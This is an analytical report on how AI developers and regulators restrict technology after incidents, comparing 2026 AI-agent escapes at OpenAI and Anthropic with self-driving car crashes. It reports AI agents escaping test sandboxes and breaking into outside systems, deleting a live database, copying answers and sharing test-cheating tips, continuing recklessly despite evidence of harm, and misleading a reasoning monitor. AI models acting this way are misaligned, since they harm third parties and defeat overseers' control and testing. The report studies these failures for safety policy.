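A vendor can change what every customer's AI may do by changing a default setting. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, deleted a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate the databases used for development from those used by live apps. One customer's accident therefore led to a narrow limit for many others, whose agents could still change development databases freely.

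### OpenAI stops and restarts its research

The incidents of July to September 2026 illustrate several of these routes. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they broke in to get the answers. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in released products. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of AI agents were involved in the escape and hundreds in the attack.

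OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could restart. A significant number of workloads were still off on August 18. OpenAI prioritized moving safety research into the more secure environments.

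OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. During the hold, the company trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to check how they behaved and test its safeguards.

OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

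OpenAI wrote that these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the breach. On August 7, it determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but that its abilities called for stricter security. The company might have delayed its largest run even without the breach, so nobody can say how much of the slowdown the breach caused.

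OpenAI had also received warnings that led to much less action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some earned rewards for it, including one that copied the answer to its task. This was important evidence about how the models might behave in other tests, but the behavior harmed no one outside OpenAI and made no headlines. OpenAI changed its research on a large scale only after similar behavior had harmed another company.

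### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic could contact at first had not noticed, so the failures might have stayed hidden without OpenAI's disclosure.

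OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment, while Claude had used an internet connection left open by mistake at Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests. Claude had also been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access. Anthropic found these incidents because it searched for the same outcome, a model online when it should not have been. It would probably have missed them if it had searched only for the fault OpenAI had described.

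Six runs in 141,006 is an average of about 1 in 23,500. All six took place in environments built by one partner, so the average understates the risk in that partner's tests and overstates it in the others. If the partner accounted for 5,000 of the runs, for example, its rate would have been about 1 in 830.

OpenAI reported a similar problem at the same partner, Irregular. One of its models had attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of a test, because the test environment was accidentally connected to the internet. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the wider pattern as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". Any other developer that used Irregular had a strong reason to check its own tests, whichever models it was using.

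In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

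Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones.

The investigation also changed Anthropic's view of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers want). It argued that Claude had believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

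To test that belief, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record of its incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued its task despite the possible harm. In a simulation based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

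The choice of limits depended on what caused the incidents. Closing the accidental internet connection would have been enough if the causes were purely operational, but if the models were also reckless, the next open connection or badly written instruction could lead to another attack. Anthropic changed its test environments and its training, and added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape. In later checks, that monitor reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led that monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

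Anthropic also passed new limits on to other organizations by asking everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should normally block internet access, confirm before each test that the block works, and monitor the model as it runs. They should also check that the task is possible, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another way to succeed. In their instructions, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet.

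These practices address the known causes fairly precisely. They apply to cybersecurity tests that partners run on their own systems, not to ordinary customers whose models have the usual safeguards.

Shared reputation may have influenced how Anthropic described these incidents. Its July report praised OpenAI for publishing its findings, then listed ways its own incidents differed. Most of the differences were real, and readers needed to know them, but the list also served to protect Anthropic from the criticism OpenAI was receiving. One of the points on the list was the diagnosis that Anthropic later revised.

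### A call for everyone to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

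*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry attributed the training pauses to the letter. The letter may have made the pauses easier to justify, but it can't explain the earliest measures. OpenAI restricted its research runs immediately after the breach, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests five days before the letter appeared.

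One reason companies may under-correct is that a company that pauses alone bears the whole cost and may lose customers to a rival that continues, while everyone benefits if the pause prevents a disaster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter's signatories acknowledged this problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

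Competition can also make companies more cautious, at least in public. Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to go public, were competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to fall behind. These pressures give a company reason to announce a pause but keep it short.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable slowdowns outsiders could verify, not decisions each company made for itself. Serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time companies should act before anything goes badly wrong.

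### OpenAI's second escape

On September 20, an OpenAI agent again got out of a restricted environment. In its report, which Kahn quotes, OpenAI said the agent was taking a test of its ability to search for information. It was not supposed to have internet access but found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a mechanism for shutting the model down also failed.

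OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparation for AI risks, wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models until it strengthened its systems.

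By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had acted without permission online. Some had affected government websites in the US and Australia. Fortune (2026) reported that in another, agents took over a wiki site and used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. These incidents had all happened before OpenAI stopped the Hugging Face attack on July 20. They showed that the problem had been larger than OpenAI first thought, not that its new measures had failed, although the growing list made the situation look as if it were getting worse.

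The September escape is different because it happened after the new measures were in place, and Kahn concludes that they were not enough. There may have been more than one failure that weekend, since the research organization Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

### Whether the companies did too much or too little

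OpenAI's initial broad halt was reasonable on the evidence it had in July. Its models had gotten past a barrier that the company relied on, and the company could not yet tell which other runs were exposed. Leaving those runs on during the investigation could have led to further attacks on outsiders, who had not agreed to the risk. OpenAI then restarted one workload at a time, which kept the halt from staying broader than necessary.

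The duration is harder to defend. The September escape shows that OpenAI restarted at least some work before it had found an important gap in its controls. The decision may still have been reasonable at the time, because testing can't find every weakness and waiting for certainty would mean never restarting. The known harm in September was also much smaller than in July. But OpenAI had already red-teamed its research environments during the first pause, so its promise to do more before ending the second deserves some caution. The promise would be more convincing if outsiders could see what the tests covered and found.

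Anthropic's response fits its evidence better in some ways. It stopped the kind of test that had gone wrong, searched for more cases, and restarted under conditions tied to the causes it had found. It paused only its higher-risk training environments, although news reports sometimes described this as a pause in training unreleased models. Some other measures in the same news stories were not reactions to the incidents. For example, Anthropic had begun in April to move about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

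Anthropic wrote that some of its measures go further than its four incidents strictly require, because proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them all. The extra measures are easier to justify given OpenAI's evidence that a model can break out of an environment that really is sealed. Judged only by Anthropic's own incidents, they might look like an over-correction, but Anthropic would have been unwise to wait for one of its own models to break out of a sealed environment before adding them.

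The organization's larger mistakes came from too little caution. Before July, it had reviewed only a sample of many test records, and only after the tests had finished. Its first search missed an incident, and its first explanation was too generous to its models. It did not turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October.

### Whether ordinary companies cut back too

The summer's failures gave most companies only limited reason to restrict their own AI. The incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI described in most detail happened in tests with reduced safeguards, and a company that uses AI to answer customers' emails doesn't ask it to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked most of the behaviour. A company whose agents can run code and reach the internet still had good reason to check what those agents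 can access, especially if it had removed some safeguards itself.

The developers did not generally pull back their own products. OpenAI was rolling out Astra by early September, according to Fortune, less than two months after the breach. In October, Amazon urged its software engineers to use AI every day. But both companies sell AI, so their choices may not represent those of a hospital or a bank.

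Surveys from before July 2026 provide only a baseline. In a 2025 survey by SailPoint, 80 percent of companies reported that their AI agents had taken unintended actions, and 44 percent had policies for securing the agents. SailPoint sells software that controls access to company systems, so it benefits if customers worry about agents. The figures suggest that many companies had set few limits on agents a year before the Hugging Face breach, but they don't cover what anyone did after it.

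There is little good survey evidence from after July. Mittal and colleagues surveyed individual users that summer, not companies, and had no earlier results for comparison. To measure a reaction to the breach, researchers would need to ask the same companies the same questions before and after it. They would also need to ask about permissions, such as whether an agent can send an email or change a live database without approval, because a manager can become much more worried about AI without changing any of these.

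Even a clear fall in permissions might not be a response to the incident. In June 2025, the research company Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear benefits or inadequate risk controls. Some companies would therefore have withdrawn agents in the autumn of 2026 even if OpenAI's models had never left their test environment. The number of agents in use was also changing, so a company could tighten its rules for each agent and still delegate more work to AI overall.

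## How incidents change regulation: the case of self-driving cars

A company that restricts its own AI after an incident can lift the restriction a week later, but a regulator's limit may take years to write or remove, and it can bind companies that had no part in the incident. Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence on how governments react to AI failures, because they have driven on public roads for years and have sometimes hurt people.

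### How an event becomes a rule

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that moves a problem up the policy agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in the 1990s so that researchers could study such events systematically. By his definition, the event must be fairly rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and affect a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn about it at almost the same time, so officials have no chance to agree on an explanation in private first.

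*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) used natural disasters and industrial accidents to show that most such events change which issues dominate a field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to widen the issue while others try to contain it. After a self-driving taxi injures someone, a taxi drivers' union might call for a ban on all driverless cars, while the manufacturer talks about one software fault. The theory predicts attention and mobilization, but not necessarily a new law. It would be wrong about self-driving cars if officials kept discussing the same issues after serious crashes as before.

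John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains why only some events lead to new laws. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone else cares about the problem. An event then opens a brief window in which a proposal can pass if it is ready and the politics are favorable. For example, Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, then extended its reactors' lives in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it returned to a phase-out within months, although the accident had revealed little new about German reactors. Kingdon's account would be wrong if governments often wrote successful rules from scratch after an incident, or if ready proposals did no better than others.

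Birkland (2018) considers Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event too broad, and is cautious about the claim that events speed up policy adoption by making a problem clearer. Kingdon's framework also does not easily explain why policy often stays the same, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In a rival theory, Baumgartner and Jones attribute this stability to small groups that control how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy changes in bursts when such a group loses control.

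Neither theory predicts whether the response will be too large. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give a reason to expect that it sometimes will be. In an availability cascade, each person who repeats a story about a danger makes it easier for others to recall, so the danger seems more likely and more people repeat the story. Some people join in because they take others' concern as evidence, while some who have doubts keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists, companies and politicians can start a cascade deliberately, which Kuran and Sunstein think sometimes helps society and sometimes harms it. They suggest giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and creating an accessible scientific database of risks.

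If cascades drive regulation, limits should follow publicity more closely than risk. Cases where regulators ignore a heavily publicized failure, or keep their response close to the evidence, count against the theory. The theory is also easy to overuse, since anyone who dislikes a rule can call the concern behind it a cascade.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (*Fear of Democracy*, 2006) object that Sunstein's approach overlooks how people's views of risk reflect their values. Someone in San Francisco may accept that robotaxis crash less often than human drivers and still resent a company testing them on the streets without asking residents. Crash rates don't address that complaint, and a regulator who responds to it has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

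Two definitions from the political scientist Moshe Maor help in judging a response. In a 2012 article, he defined policy over-reaction as policy that imposes social costs without producing benefits that offset them. He later defined under-reaction as a response to an increased risk that is systematically too slow or insufficient, or no response at all. These definitions can give the wrong verdict if someone leaves out an important cost or benefit. Maor also counts costs and benefits that people only perceive, so a ban that reassures the public without making anyone safer may be an over-reaction if only actual benefits count, but not if perceived benefits count too.

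### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The Board named the employee, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight. (Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame the human when a human and a machine both make a mistake.)

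Uber stopped all testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days after the crash. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests on public roads. Toyota's reason was the crash's possible emotional effect on its test drivers, not a concern that its cars shared Uber's faults. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its cars on the road. Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, with two employees in each car, and sold its self-driving division two years later.

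Governments restricted Uber but did little to restrict the industry. California's first rules for driverless cars took effect on April 2, two weeks after the crash. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that the state gave Waymo its first permit to test without a driver in October. Another 60 companies still had approval to test with a driver. In December, Waymo opened a paid ride service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe.

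This is hard to explain as a cascade that forced regulators to act. Kingdon's account fits better, because the proposal California had ready would allow driverless cars. In the US Congress, however, a bill to loosen federal rules stalled that year. The crash may have hurt its chances, but several senators had already objected to it on safety grounds.

The public became more fearful after the Uber crash. AAA, an American motoring organization, found that 63 percent of US drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car in late 2017 and 73 percent in April 2018. The crash may not explain the whole rise, because the figure had been 78 percent in early 2017, before any such crash, and a Tesla on Autopilot also crashed fatally in California five days after Uber's car did. The figure was still 71 percent in January 2019, so fear had eased little, if at all.

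Psychologists had warned of a stronger reaction. Kahl (2021), in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars*, summarizes a paper by Shariff and colleagues, who expected outsized reactions to accidents that could slow or stall the adoption of self-driving cars. They suggested "fear placebos", visible but cheap concessions that would calm the public without holding back manufacturers. The governor's suspension of Uber may have worked partly as a fear placebo, but flaws in Uber's safety procedures were also a good reason for it.

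### What Cruise did, and what it left out

After a crash that its car did not start, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), lost much more than Uber had. In 2021, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given Cruise and Waymo permits to charge passengers. In August 2023, another state agency let Cruise expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck.

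At the time, the DMV's only formal power over a company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV complained that the crash video Cruise showed officials ended before the dragging. On October 24, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country.

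Cruise disputed that it had shown only part of the video. A law firm it hired found that employees had meant to play the whole video but had internet problems. The firm also found that nobody told the officials about the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. These problems call for different corrections. The dragging came from a software fault, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. A suspension based only on that fault could have ended once the new software had been tested.

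Concealment is a different problem, because regulators rely on companies' own records to learn how often their cars fail. If Cruise left out the worst part of a crash it knew officials were investigating, the DMV had good reason to doubt its reports of less noticeable failures. Penalizing concealment is not an over-correction against self-driving technology, even if the technology is safer than a human driver. The suspension could still have been an over-correction against Cruise if it had continued after the company proved its reports were reliable, but Cruise never did so.

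The DMV's treatment of Waymo helps separate the two motives. Waymo kept its permit to carry passengers in the same city and drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A regulator reacting mainly against driverless cars would probably have restricted both companies.

In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension contributed to both problems by keeping Cruise's cars off the road while Waymo grew, but GM might have made the same decision later without it. Judging the DMV's response by GM's withdrawal would make it seem more severe than it was, because the DMV ordered Cruise only to stop driving without a human in California.

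### New rules for smaller responses

The Cruise episode also led California to change its regulators' powers. A 2024 law required companies to keep an emergency telephone line and allowed emergency officials to order robotaxis out of an area. The DMV issued its first draft of new regulations in August 2024 and adopted the final version on April 28, 2026, more than two and a half years after the crash.

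The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size and operating hours, and the roads, areas and weather in which its cars drive. It can also require a human in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a limit by submitting data that show how it has corrected the problem. According to the State Assembly's account, these powers mirror the voluntary cut that the DMV negotiated with Cruise before the October crash. So officials had tried a version of the idea before the event that drew the most attention, as Kingdon would expect. But the policy window stayed open for much longer than a "brief" period.

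The rules also permitted more autonomy by opening California's roads to heavy self-driving trucks, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced.

They also improve the information behind future decisions. The DMV had learned about cars stranded in traffic only from social media and news reports, so it mostly heard about incidents someone chose to film or write about. Companies must now report these incidents, along with certain system failures and the total miles their vehicles travel, so officials can calculate failure rates. This is close to the remedy Kuran and Sunstein suggested, although most of the data still come from the companies.

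### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It then updated its software to handle construction and emergency closures better, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Freeway rides began to return in late July.

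On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public six days later.

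The DMV told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it had acted because the cars kept entering active work zones even after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) adds that the limit will stay until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, but the DMV gave no date.

Waymo then also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It told *Newsweek* that it wanted to evaluate its performance, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Extending the pause was sensible if the cars in those cities ran the same software. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel and kept its driverless service on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By November 30, it had issued two more safety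 recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The strongest argument against the ban is Waymo's overall record. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer such crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026.

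TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles that also favored Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. The studies cover different periods and may count different crashes, so the 68 and 82 percent figures could both be right.

But these averages are weak evidence about freeway construction zones. Passengers could take freeway rides for only about half a year before the first pause, so those rides probably make up a small part of the record. Crash counts also leave out near misses, such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anyone. According to Waymo, the November incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but workers could have been in the way.

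Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated, but they were a known type of failure that had returned after a repair. That recurrence matters more than the number of incidents because it is good evidence that the repair was incomplete. To estimate how dangerous the cars still were, the DMV would need to know how many construction closures they had handled correctly since July.

Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives another reason for caution in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect the current system. Reimer also thinks robotaxis need to be much safer than human drivers to expand, a standard based on what the public will accept. A city that barred robotaxis until they met that standard would have more injuries from human drivers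 in the meantime.

### Limits by road and full suspensions

The three episodes differ in what the authorities restricted and in what else happened.

| Episode | What authorities restricted | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Uber's tests in Arizona | Uber never resumed there | Uber returned to Pittsburgh after nine months; Waymo expanded |
| Cruise, 2023 | All Cruise driving without a human in California | Cruise never regained its permits | GM left the robotaxi business; California wrote new rules |
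| Waymo, 2026 | Waymo's driverless cars on California freeways | Until Waymo proves a correction | Waymo paused freeway rides elsewhere; city rides continued |

When the rest of a service is safe, restricting it by road type leads to fewer injuries than suspending it entirely. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars prevented about three injury crashes per million miles, so if the DMV had suspended the whole service and passengers had made the same trips in ordinary cars, there would have been about three more injury crashes per million miles. Stopping only freeway rides avoids most of those additional crashes. It may still lead to some injuries, but nobody can calculate how many without a separate crash rate for Waymo's freeway driving.

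Pony.ai, another self-driving car company, is an example of what a regulator may do when its only available penalty is a large one. In October 2021, one of the company's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away its permit. Federal investigators traced the crash to a rare error in which a tiny rounding difference made the car's software shut down. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the investigators decided that the three affected cars did not need to leave the road permanently. The DMV restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver. That fault alone would hardly justify keeping the cars off the road for months after the repair, although the company later lost its permit again over its safety drivers.

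A narrow limit may not address the cause of the problem. City streets also have construction zones and emergency vehicles, so if Waymo's cars have trouble recognizing them anywhere, a freeway ban removes only part of the danger. Higher speeds make the same mistake more dangerous on a freeway, which is a good reason to start there, but a regulator should still ask how often the cars make that mistake on other roads. Full suspension makes more sense when the regulator can't trust the company's answer, as with Cruise, or when the fault could appear on any road.

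### What Japan's nuclear shutdown cost

Regulators rarely find out how much harm results from restricting a technology, because accident reports don't record that a safer technology would have prevented the accident. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argues that precautions create hazards of their own and that people notice some hazards more readily than others. Japan's response to Fukushima is one of the few cases in which researchers have tried to measure the harm from the less noticeable hazards.

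After the accident, Japan's other reactors closed one by one for inspections, and by May 2012 all of them were off. Apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) studied the effects of Japan's decision to stop nuclear power after the accident. Electricity prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used when prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather, when people need heating most. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28 percent of its population. For comparison, they cite an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around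 the plant. They concluded that the decision to stop nuclear power had probably killed more people than the accident.

That comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was an over-correction, because the evacuation deaths had already happened and no shutdown could prevent them. The right comparison is with the deaths the shutdown could be expected to prevent, which depend on how likely another accident was.

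Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted about ten core meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, as a rough estimate, keeping about 50 reactors off for three years avoids about a 10 percent chance of a meltdown. If another accident would also have caused about 1,232 deaths, the shutdown prevented roughly 127 deaths on average, a tenth of the number that Neidell and colleagues attribute to higher prices. The accident would have had to cause more than 12,000 deaths for the shutdown to prevent as many deaths as the higher prices caused. Someone who thinks Japan's reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average, or who fears an accident near Tokyo, could still defend a shutdown. A shutdown would also have avoided the risk of contaminated land and lost homes, which a count of deaths leaves out.

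The estimate of deaths from higher electricity prices is also uncertain, because the effect of those prices is hard to separate from the effects of changing fuel prices and the government's requests to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributed extra deaths in hot weather to Japan's energy-saving campaigns. This supports the broader claim that using less electricity was dangerous, but through a different mechanism and in a different season. Neidell and colleagues also did not count deaths from the additional air pollution, and including them would make the shutdown look worse.

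The comparison between nuclear power and self-driving cars is limited. A nuclear accident can force a whole region to evacuate, whereas most car crashes harm a few people, and a city that suspends robotaxis still has buses and human drivers. But in both cases, whether a shutdown makes people safer depends on what they use instead.

### Regulators who wait until someone is hurt

Many critics think California's regulators did too little. San Francisco's transportation authority warned the state in January 2023 that robotaxis were blocking traffic, sometimes for hours. It listed emergency calls about stopped or erratic cars and asked the state not to let Waymo operate commercially throughout the city. It added that many failures happened late at night, when few people were around to report them. The state still let Cruise expand that August, two months before its car dragged the pedestrian.

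Police had little power to act either. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes years of illegal or unsafe driving by autonomous cars before California gave officers a way to cite the manufacturers. Until 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. Maor's definition of under-reaction includes a slow response to repeated warnings, even if a severe penalty follows later.

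Waymo's return to the freeways supports this view. The company issued a recall, updated its software and paused freeway driving for about two months, but its cars were entering construction zones again by November. Either the tests before the return were inadequate or they missed an important kind of closure. The first pause therefore looks too short in hindsight, and a second one that lasts until Waymo proves that its repair works looks more proportionate.

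The warnings before Cruise's crash are weaker evidence than they appear. A car that stops and blocks a street has a different fault from one that moves when it should stay still, so a rule against blocking traffic might not have prevented the dragging. After a serious injury, people also search for earlier warnings, but they seldom look for similar warnings that led to nothing. And the DMV did act before the injury, by persuading Cruise to halve its fleet.

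Still, a regulator who can only ignore a problem or close a company has a strong incentive to wait until an injury makes closure easy to defend. The power to impose smaller limits should reduce both delays and unnecessary closures. In November, the DMV imposed such a limit on Waymo, citing incidents in which no one was hurt. The new rules also require a company to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer a commercial service. That could expose obvious faults before the cars carry passengers, but it is far too little driving to show that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

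## Whether the limits and the lessons last

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving ends when the company proves that it has corrected the problem. Many limits that companies put on their own AI systems have no such condition. Some stay in force long after engineers have fixed the fault, because no one has much reason to remove them. Others lapse while the danger remains, because people stop paying attention. A company can make both mistakes at once, for example by keeping an approval step that catches almost nothing while neglecting its monitoring.

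### Limits that nobody removes

Suppose the company whose AI agent pays invoices has an inattentive clerk approve all 1,000 payments a day. The check costs $100 a day in wages. The clerk catches only 5 percent of the errors, which prevents $100 a day in expected losses. Engineers then repair the agent and cut its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The check still costs $100 a day, but it now prevents only $10 a day in expected losses.

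Removing the check would save the company about $22,500 over 250 working days, but the manager who removes it will get little credit because hardly anyone notices such a saving. The agent will probably misdirect two or three payments a year, and the clerk would miss 19 out of 20 of them. If a payment goes wrong just after the manager has removed the check, the manager will have to explain why, whereas with the check still in place the manager could say that the company took precautions.

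Good evidence on how often organizations keep such limits too long is hard to find, partly because unnecessary rules rarely cause incidents that anyone investigates. A limit is probably easier to lift when staff want the tool back and the company can offer a safer version, as Samsung could within about six months of its chatbot ban.

An expiry date makes a limit easier to end, because someone then has to argue for keeping it. Amazon's "code safety reset" was reportedly set to last 90 days. But a limit with only an expiry date can end before anyone has tested the repair. California's new rules for self-driving cars avoid this by letting a company ask to have a limit removed once it has supporting data, which also gives the company a reason to collect that data.

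### How attention to safety fades

The best-known study of fading attention is Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler's *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). The researchers developed their theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. They argue that a serious error pushes an organization towards safety and away from other goals, such as innovation. As this effect weakens, the organization returns to its other goals, and the new activities lead to another error.

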